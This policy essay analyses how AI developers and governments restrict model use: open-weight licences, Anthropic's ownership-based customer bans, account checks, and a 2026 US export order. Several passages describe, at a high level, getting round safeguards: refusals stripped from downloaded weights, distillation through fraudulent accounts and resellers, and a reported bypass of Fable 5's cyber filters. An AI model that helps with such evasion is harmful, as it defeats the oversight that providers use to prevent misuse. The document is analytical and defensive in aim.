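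The researchers compared each model's licence with the licence of the software that used it. They counted a violation when the two conflicted, for instance when the software's licence dropped terms that the model's licence required it to keep. They found violations in 128,568 of 362,424 cases, or 35.5%. About 85% of these involved a model with an AI-specific licence, which often restricts use, in software with a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything. Only 0.4% of the projects using models with AI-specific licences kept those terms. Projects kept copyleft licences, which are older and require derived software to stay open on the same terms, in 25.3% of cases.

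The 35.5% figure probably overstates how often programmers broke a licence. A short program that fetches Llama from Hugging Face doesn't contain Llama, and its user will normally see Meta's terms when downloading the model. It is debatable whether the programmer must include them too. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers read AI-specific licences. When they applied an EU compatibility table designed for ordinary software, the violation rate fell to 3.2%. They consider that table inadequate because it overlooks use restrictions, which is a fair criticism.

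Jewitt and colleagues also found that choosing a different licence for the software would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, so most seem to result from carelessness. The researchers did not measure whether anyone used a model for something its licence forbids.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) avoids the problem of software that only fetches a model. It examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of derived models with those of the models they came from. A retrained Llama is still built from Llama's weights, so Meta's terms clearly should go with it. When a derived model's licence differed from the original's, the change tended to be from a restrictive licence, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to a permissive or copyleft one. The study concludes that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued. Their lack of fear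 was reasonable, since no developer had sued anyone over such terms by the end of 2024.

Buyers had to sign Lundbeck's form to get its pentobarbital, but a model's licence is usually a text file that accompanies the weights, and anyone who copies the weights can leave it out.

### Choosing another model

A user who wants to comply with Meta's ban can download a different model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found RAILs on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi are among the well-known model families with no use restrictions. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Chinese company Moonshot attaches conditions to its Kimi K3, but they concern payment and branding and don't apply to internal use. A defence ministry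 that ran the model only for its own staff would probably not have to meet them.

A ban by one developer therefore has about as little effect as Mylan's restriction had in Virginia, where the state bought the same paralytic from another manufacturer. The restrictions on execution drugs became much harder to avoid once all 25 approved manufacturers had adopted them. Nothing similar has happened among open-weight developers, and Meta moved in the opposite direction by licensing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

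Open-weight models also weaken the restrictions on closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Part of the progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

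How much a refusal harms the user depends on the task. A downloaded model can probably summarise maintenance manuals well enough today if closed models could already do it well a year ago. But a customer who needs the newest abilities will stay several months behind for as long as the gap between closed and downloadable models lasts, which could matter a great deal to someone trying to find a software flaw before the other side fixes it.

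Substitutes are also cheaper than in the drug cases. States that lost access to manufactured pentobarbital sometimes paid a secret supplier tens of thousands of dollars or more for a dose. A downloaded model is often free, and the hardware to run it is becoming easier to get. Meta reports that the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers. Retraining a model takes more hardware. Hugging Face recommends at least eight data-centre chips to retrain all of Muse Glimmer, which has only 30 billion parameters, but a government or a medium-sized company could easily rent those.

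### Removing an ability before release

A developer can also try to build the restriction into the weights by leaving the relevant material out of training, so that the model doesn't learn the ability. A user who wants the ability then has to teach it to the model, which takes data, skill and computing power. This restriction applies to every copy, whatever happens to the licence. Teaching the model to refuse is not enough, because people can remove refusals from downloaded weights. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in models altered this way.

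Hacking is an obvious ability to remove. In its assessment of Kimi K3, the UK institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported. Leaving material about cyberattacks out of training may remove only part of this ability, because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning, which most customers want.

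Removing more of the model's abilities could make it worse at ordinary programming. It could also affect security firms that use such models to test their clients' networks, much as an export control on propofol could have affected surgical patients. Some misuse needs no special ability. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one.

This method is even less suited to a ban on military use. Oracle's maintenance work for the military needs the same abilities as maintenance work for an airline, and ChatBIT's makers, like most office users, wanted a model that could sort information and answer questions. Lundbeck could not have solved its problem by changing the drug either, because a larger dose of the same sedative kills the prisoner.

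## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers and the limits of account checks

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so its customers depend on it for every request, and it can stop serving them at any time. It already refused to sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the refusal to Chinese-controlled companies in other countries.

### The ownership rule

Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic therefore now restricts customers by ownership as well as location. It bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where it does not offer its products, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places.

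A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Beijing company clearly falls under the ban. A company with a 30% Chinese shareholder probably doesn't, unless the shareholder controls it in some other way, such as by appointing most of the directors. Indirect ownership is harder to judge. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a software firm, the Beijing company's share of the software firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), yet it can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such a case, though the general test of control would presumably cover it.

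Anthropic's main argument was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic said these companies' subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving foreign militaries and intelligence services. They could also use it to improve their own models through distillation, and then compete with American and allied technology companies. This last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies. The security reasons may still be sound, but an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

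Anthropic said its terms already excluded customers in China, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change when it called the ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The ownership test was new, and The Decoder listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect.

The ban applies to customers because of who controls them, whatever they use Claude for. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore loses access just as a company that works for the Chinese military does. Lundbeck likewise cut off prisons in states that carried out executions, whatever they wanted the drug for. By contrast, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which lists forbidden uses, focuses on how people use the products and doesn't exclude any industry as such.

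### The rule in late 2026

Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The day before, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even if they worked abroad. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described this as a tightening of the rules for Russian companies and said it would apply to access through cloud platforms.

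The rule was older than these reports suggested. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the current page on supported regions with an archived version from May and found them identical. That comparison can't show whether Anthropic changed anything between September 2025 and May 2026. The 2025 announcement, for example, mentioned majority stakes held by companies, while the current rule also counts stakes held by people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called the October update a clarification.

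The rule now excludes anyone physically in an unsupported region, such as China or Russia. It also excludes companies registered or headquartered there and, according to Meduza, their employees in other countries, such as a German in Berlin who works for a Moscow company. Companies anywhere in the world are excluded if they are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from an unsupported region. The rule does not exclude people by citizenship, so a Russian who has moved to Germany and works for a German company may use Claude.

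### What Anthropic can do that Lundbeck could not

Lundbeck could refuse a buyer only before it shipped the drug, but an API provider can refuse a customer at every request. Each request comes with an account, a network address, a timestamp and the text itself, and the provider can compare it with all of the account's other requests.

Anthropic's software can block some answers before the user gets them. If the company suspects a breach, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Closing an account works faster than anything a drug company could do to a prison. Missouri kept its carton of propofol for eleven months after the distributor asked for it back, but a customer that loses access to Claude has no leftover supply to use. The customer does keep the answers it has already received, which matters a great deal if those answers are what it wanted.

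Anthropic also began checking some customers' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), and may ask for a government identity document and a selfie. Unauthorised resale can prompt a check, as can access from an unsupported region. In both cases, the customer has already been using the model before the check.

A passport can show that an employee in Singapore is who she says she is, but not who owns her employer. Anthropic would have to learn that from company registers, shareholder lists or the customer itself. The US government has started to require similar checks in the chip trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centres to look into whether people or companies in listed countries own or control their customers.

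### Sixteen million exchanges

The best evidence on how well account checks work is a case in which they failed for a while. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the requests were after |
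|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | About 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use |

The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily send that many, so an account with average traffic might not have looked unusual. Individual requests could look harmless too. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning. The request became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

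Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used network addresses and other technical data to attribute the traffic to particular companies. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that data from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

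Anthropic had the evidence in its own records, which no drug company investigating a diversion could have relied on. Fresenius Kabi couldn't even prove that Nebraska's vials were its own. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

But Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges each company had collected before Anthropic noticed. Unlike most misuse, distillation yields answers that remain useful after the account is closed. If MiniMax had most of its 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic acted, closing the accounts would have stopped it from collecting more, but it could still have used the ones it had.

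### The replies and the doubts

None of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, which would have exposed its detection methods and its customers' data. Its account is detailed, and a provider is well placed to count its own traffic, but it is harder for outsiders to check the attribution to particular companies.

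Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and says leading AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the companies it accuses had no permission, lied to get accounts, and were in a region it doesn't serve. The fraud is the strongest part of this complaint. A company that paid for Claude under its own name and then trained on the answers would still have broken Anthropic's terms, but the case would look more like a commercial dispute.

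Anthropic gave too little evidence for its larger claim that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges measures how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. The claim is least convincing for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were only 50% more than the 100,000 dialogue records used to build ChatBIT, an amount a Meta vice president dismissed as a drop in the ocean. A small set of well-chosen examples can still teach a model something specific, such as how to grade answers, and the claim is more plausible for MiniMax, which collected 13 million exchanges. But Anthropic also used the disclosure to argue for chip export controls, which it had long supported and which would hold back its competitors.

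The problem continued after the disclosure. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) says that in June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another very large distillation campaign. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports from early July that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had adopted a rule meant to stop this use of foreign subsidiaries.

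### What the requests don't show

Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program may want to repair it or break into it, and the request can be worded the same way in both cases. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Many of the individual requests behind a fabricated news site would be hard to tell from a real editor's, because the deception lies in how the article is used afterwards, which the provider doesn't see.

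The provider can ask customers to state their purpose, as Pfizer did with government buyers. Those statements might help in court later, but they would do little to stop a customer already using false identities.

Splitting a task makes its purpose even harder to see. If each account handles only one harmless part, the provider must link the accounts to see the whole task. If the parts go to different providers, no single company has all the records. Anthropic has started sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. EU export authorities notify each other of refused licences for much the same reason. Anthropic's arrangement is weaker in one respect, because a fraudulent customer can come back under a new name, while an exporter applying for a licence has to say what it is shipping and where.

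### Resellers, cloud platforms and products built on Claude

Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories in the February case used commercial services that resell access to Claude and other models without permission. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

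The grey market in model access is more resilient than any that supplied prisons. A dealer reselling rocuronium has to find someone to sell him the vials, whereas a dealer in model access needs only more accounts, which he can open faster than Missouri could find a new pharmacy. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds that fraudsters exploited most. These are also the customers that providers most want to attract with easy access.

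Cloud platforms are a different problem, because they are authorised to sell Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of the services that Chinese companies allegedly used. The cloud company signs up the customer, takes the payment and may know much more than Anthropic about who owns the customer. Anthropic's usage policy covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, but somebody still has to check each of them. If the cloud company checks them carelessly, Anthropic could threaten to withdraw Claude from the platform, but withdrawing it would also cut off every honest customer there. Anthropic could offer those customers its own API, much as Fresenius Kabi delivered propofol directly to hospitals, though a large company may take months to switch.

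A software company that builds a product on Claude may have thousands of users whose requests all reach Anthropic through one business account. Anthropic's contract requires the business customer and its users to follow the usage policy and the regional rules. These terms formally cover more people than Pfizer's, which applied only to direct buyers. But a person typing into a customer-service chatbot may not know that it runs on Claude, and Anthropic may be unable to tell that this person is in Shanghai unless the software company passes on the user's location.

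OpenAI has begun to treat some of these intermediaries as a drug company treats its wholesalers. From 20 November 2026, it requires approval for third-party services that connect users directly to its models. These include model routers, which send each request to one of several companies' models, and gateways, which give a business a single connection to many models. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes.

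The weakness of such an arrangement is that the intermediary earns money from the customers it is supposed to investigate. Akorn's wholesalers promised only their "best efforts", and Virginia still got rocuronium through Cardinal Health after X-GEN had tried to restrict it. Unlike those manufacturers, OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns itself, because the requests still pass through its models. How useful that is will depend on whether the router shows OpenAI which requests come from the same person.

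### Vetted access for models that can hack

With open sign-up, a provider lets almost anyone start and looks for misuse afterwards. This works poorly for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because an attacker may need to use it only once. Providers have therefore limited some of these abilities to customers they approve in advance. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview this way, and OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for cybersecurity work.

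Large technology companies are the easiest to admit because their identity and their need to defend their software are already well known. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. The government can also influence who is admitted. In June 2026 it allowed Anthropic to release the later Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter reported in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

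Independent researchers are much harder to judge. An identity document proves a name, and an employer or a record of reported flaws can show that someone has done honest work before, but none of this proves what the person will do next. A strict programme will turn away capable people without a well-known employer, who find many of the flaws that companies later fix, while a lenient one will admit some impostors. The February disclosure suggests that impostors are a real danger, since security research programmes were among the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

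When a provider approves an organisation, it also gives access to many people it has never assessed. An employee might misuse the model, share a login or run a request for somebody outside. The Louisiana hospital that sent hydromorphone to a prison was a legitimate buyer, and it didn't know what the drug was for. An AI provider has a better chance of noticing such a transfer, because an approved customer's requests might suddenly change. But security work is varied, and testing a new client's network could look like a change of purpose.

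Vetted access most closely resembles Lundbeck's order review, in which the company identified each buyer and obtained a signed promise before shipping. Under open sign-up, customers also accept limits on use and a ban on unauthorised resale, and they can lose access for breaking these terms, as Lundbeck's customers could, but the provider doesn't review them before giving them access. Lundbeck also stopped selling through independent wholesalers, whereas Claude remains available through cloud platforms and resellers. Lundbeck's method suited a drug with a limited number of institutional buyers. A provider with millions of users could review a few hundred security teams that way, but not every user.

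### Wrongly blocked customers and privacy

Checking millions of accounts produces many mistakes even if the check is accurate. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its automated check catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be honest. These figures are invented, apart from the 24,000, but the problem arises whenever honest customers greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. Providers therefore have good reason to ask a flagged customer for more evidence before closing the account.

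Asking users for extra evidence seems to have created new problems. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after verifying their identity with Russian documents. According to EconoTimes, holders of Chinese passports have described mixed results. One passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second on 12 November, while others kept using Claude after similar checks. Some users facing new identity checks had paid for a year or more, and some said the checks had interrupted their programming work.

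These complaints don't prove that Anthropic bans people for their nationality, because they come from the users themselves, and some of those users may have come under review for connecting from an unsupported region. The customers who kept their accounts are evidence against a blanket ban based on passports. Still, a person whom the written policy allows to use Claude could easily lose access if a reviewer treats a passport as a sign of where its holder lives or works. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often this happens. The number of closures it later reversed would help outsiders begin to estimate it.

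Monitoring also reduces privacy for customers whose accounts are never closed. A hospital that signed Lundbeck's form did not have to hand over its patients' records, but an API provider receives its customers' work, which may include unpublished code, legal documents or medical questions, and its software scans that content for signs of misuse. DeepSeek's accounts were traced to individual researchers, which shows how much a provider can learn about the people behind an account even when they are trying to hide. A dissident or a journalist could have better reasons than DeepSeek to hide their identity.

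Providers could reduce this burden by reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers and asking everyone else for less information. A student who wants help with an essay presents less risk than a customer who wants a model to attack a network, so providers have little reason to demand a passport from both. This approach helps much less with a ban based on ownership, because Anthropic also worries about Chinese-controlled companies using its models for ordinary coding and reasoning, as almost every customer does.

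## The US order of June 2026 restricting foreign access to two Claude models

Anthropic wrote its own rule against Chinese-controlled customers and could decide how quickly and how strictly to apply it. It had no such choice on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off every foreigner from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

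### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved partners who defend software.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order in a letter to Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners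 living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The identity checks it had begun in April covered only some customers. Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough, because many requests come from software that businesses have built on Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might be using the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. For example, an American firm's sales software could send Claude a request from an employee in Chicago who holds an Indian passport.

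Hospira had faced a similar problem in 2011, when it could not withhold thiopental only from prisons, so hospitals lost the drug too. Fable 5's users were better off than those hospitals because they could still use Anthropic's older models.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

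In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and work on standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their research. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The restored product is slightly more restricted for legitimate users, because the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model.

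### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The worry was reasonable in principle, because only the safeguards keep the general public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

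Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. An order restricting only Anthropic's models was therefore unlikely to keep foreigners from abilities that a Chinese model already had.

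Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. The government has published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the urgency of the letter is hard to explain.

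The comparison with other models addresses only part of the government's concern. It suggests that this bypass did little harm, but someone who has found one gap may find a wider one, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find methods that defeat its safeguards much more broadly. Its competitors' safeguards face the same risk, yet Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, but no public evidence establishes that motive.

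The order also took a defensive tool away from people who fix software. Within three days, a group of security executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that they could help America's adversaries more than its defenders (ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026)).

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through published rules and lists. It can also privately tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Kessler said it doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

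Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to explain the order's legal basis, writing that it appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

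Bloomberg had published the letter two days earlier. Lutnick cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second citation odd, because a rule about a few countries' intelligence services does not address access by Canadians or Danes.

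It is also doubtful that using a model over an API counts as an export. US regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But this rule requires a release of the technology, and a Claude user receives only answers, never the weights or the code. For years Commerce took the position that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server and can't download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

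Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's complaints about DeepSeek and MiniMax would support that argument. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

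Another theory is that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, since the user clearly receives the answer. This seems more promising than the distillation argument, but it would justify blocking only those answers, not a foreigner's request for help with a spreadsheet. To justify blocking both, Commerce would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to separate them, a factual claim that Anthropic disputes.

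On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have little left to decide, as was the case for Nevada's Supreme Court when Alvogen's midazolam was about to expire.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits API access, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. The Biden administration wrote a rule on this basis in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled advanced chips and introduced a licence requirement for sending the weights of certain closed models abroad. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials were to refuse applications by default, according to Trade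 Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

Several exceptions narrowed the presumption. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception unless they were exporting to a country under an arms embargo. Open-weight models of any size were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones.

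There were legal and practical reasons to leave published weights alone. US export regulations generally exclude published software, and an order to the developer can't retrieve copies that people abroad have already downloaded. If the weights are unpublished, the government can require the company to get a license before sending them abroad. The government has a weaker legal case for restricting API access, but an order can still work because the provider must answer every request and can stop doing so. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours of receiving a letter that a court might have found unlawful.

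The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Commerce had a published control on closed weights that it had told its staff to ignore. Enforcing it would not have achieved what he wanted, because Fable 5's weights were not leaving Anthropic's control and the rule did not cover people who only used the model.

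Commerce removed its only written control on model weights on 19 November 2026, five months after the June order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The new rule covers renting chips, not using somebody else's model, so Commerce still had no written rule on who may use a model over an API.

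For new models, the administration relies on a voluntary scheme set up by an executive order of 2 June. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get it early. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. After the June restrictions on the two Claude models, developers may feel pressure to join. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

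### Can a control on a model file hold?

Michael Aaron Cody, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, thinks such controls are futile because a trained model is a file that someone can send abroad in seconds, while chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. He compares a model to encryption software, which the US government treated as a munition in the 1990s. Officials investigated Phil Zimmermann for spreading his email encryption program, but the Clinton administration found that it could not contain published mathematics, and by 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls.

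The comparison with Zimmermann's program fits open-weight models well but Fable 5 poorly. His program was already in circulation, and other programmers could build their own from published methods. Nobody can work out Fable 5's weights from a published paper, so a foreign government would have to steal them or persuade an insider to hand them over. The June order didn't test whether Anthropic can prevent that, because the dispute concerned customers who never had the weights.

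A control on unpublished model weights can probably hold for as long as the developer's security does, but a single stolen copy would defeat it. Even without a theft, the control becomes less useful as other developers catch up. The 2025 rule allowed for this by exempting any closed model that an open-weight one had overtaken. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so even a perfectly enforced control on weights would provide a delay of only several months. Defenders could use that time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities, but such a short delay is of little use for most other purposes.

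Cody argues more convincingly that the order achieved little because GPT-5.5 remained available. He also takes the government's retreat as a sign that it could not sustain the restriction. But Commerce lifted the controls only after Anthropic had built a new filter and made a series of commitments, so the order may have worked as pressure on the company even though it did a poor job of keeping hacking tools from foreigners.

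### Nationality instead of purpose

The EU's drug rule depends on what the buyer will do with the drug, so a hospital in a country that executes people can still get it. The June order depended only on the user's nationality. A Canadian bank's security team could not use Fable 5 to repair the bank's own software. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using the model.

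Lundbeck also used the buyer's identity to judge how the drug would be used, but the prisons it refused were few and were the buyers most likely to misuse it. Foreign nationals are most of the world's population, and hardly any of them plan cyberattacks.

Officials could fairly reply that purpose is much harder to establish for a model than for a drug. A European exporter can get a signed undertaking from a hospital, but a request to find a software flaw doesn't show what the user will do with it. Nationality appears on a document, but Anthropic wasn't able to check the documents, which weakens this defence.

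The EU also assumes that legitimate trade will continue, and it gives standing permission for exports to many countries. Lutnick's first letter allowed Anthropic to apply for individual licences, but the company could not do that for a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. His second letter, which listed approved organisations, was much closer to the European approach. If Commerce had started with such a list or exempted allied countries, many defenders could have kept their access throughout.

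Another difference is that the EU's rule binds every exporter of the listed drugs, so a buyer refused by one European manufacturer can't turn to another. Lutnick's order bound only Anthropic, whose customers could move to OpenAI the same evening.

Commerce corrected the design of its restrictions faster than the EU did. European manufacturers waited more than four years after the EU listed thiopental for rules that let them export to several buyers under one authorisation, while Anthropic's approved partners waited two weeks. It helped that Commerce was dealing with a single company, and that those denied access included American firms and government agencies.

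## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses and the Pentagon's response

The Commerce Department's June order was meant to reduce the number of people who could use Anthropic's newest models. Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop the last two limits, so the government tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from doing business with the company.

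### The agreement and the two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

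Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a human decision.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it worried both that Claude would collect more than its user intended and that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but might strengthen the objection to surveillance.

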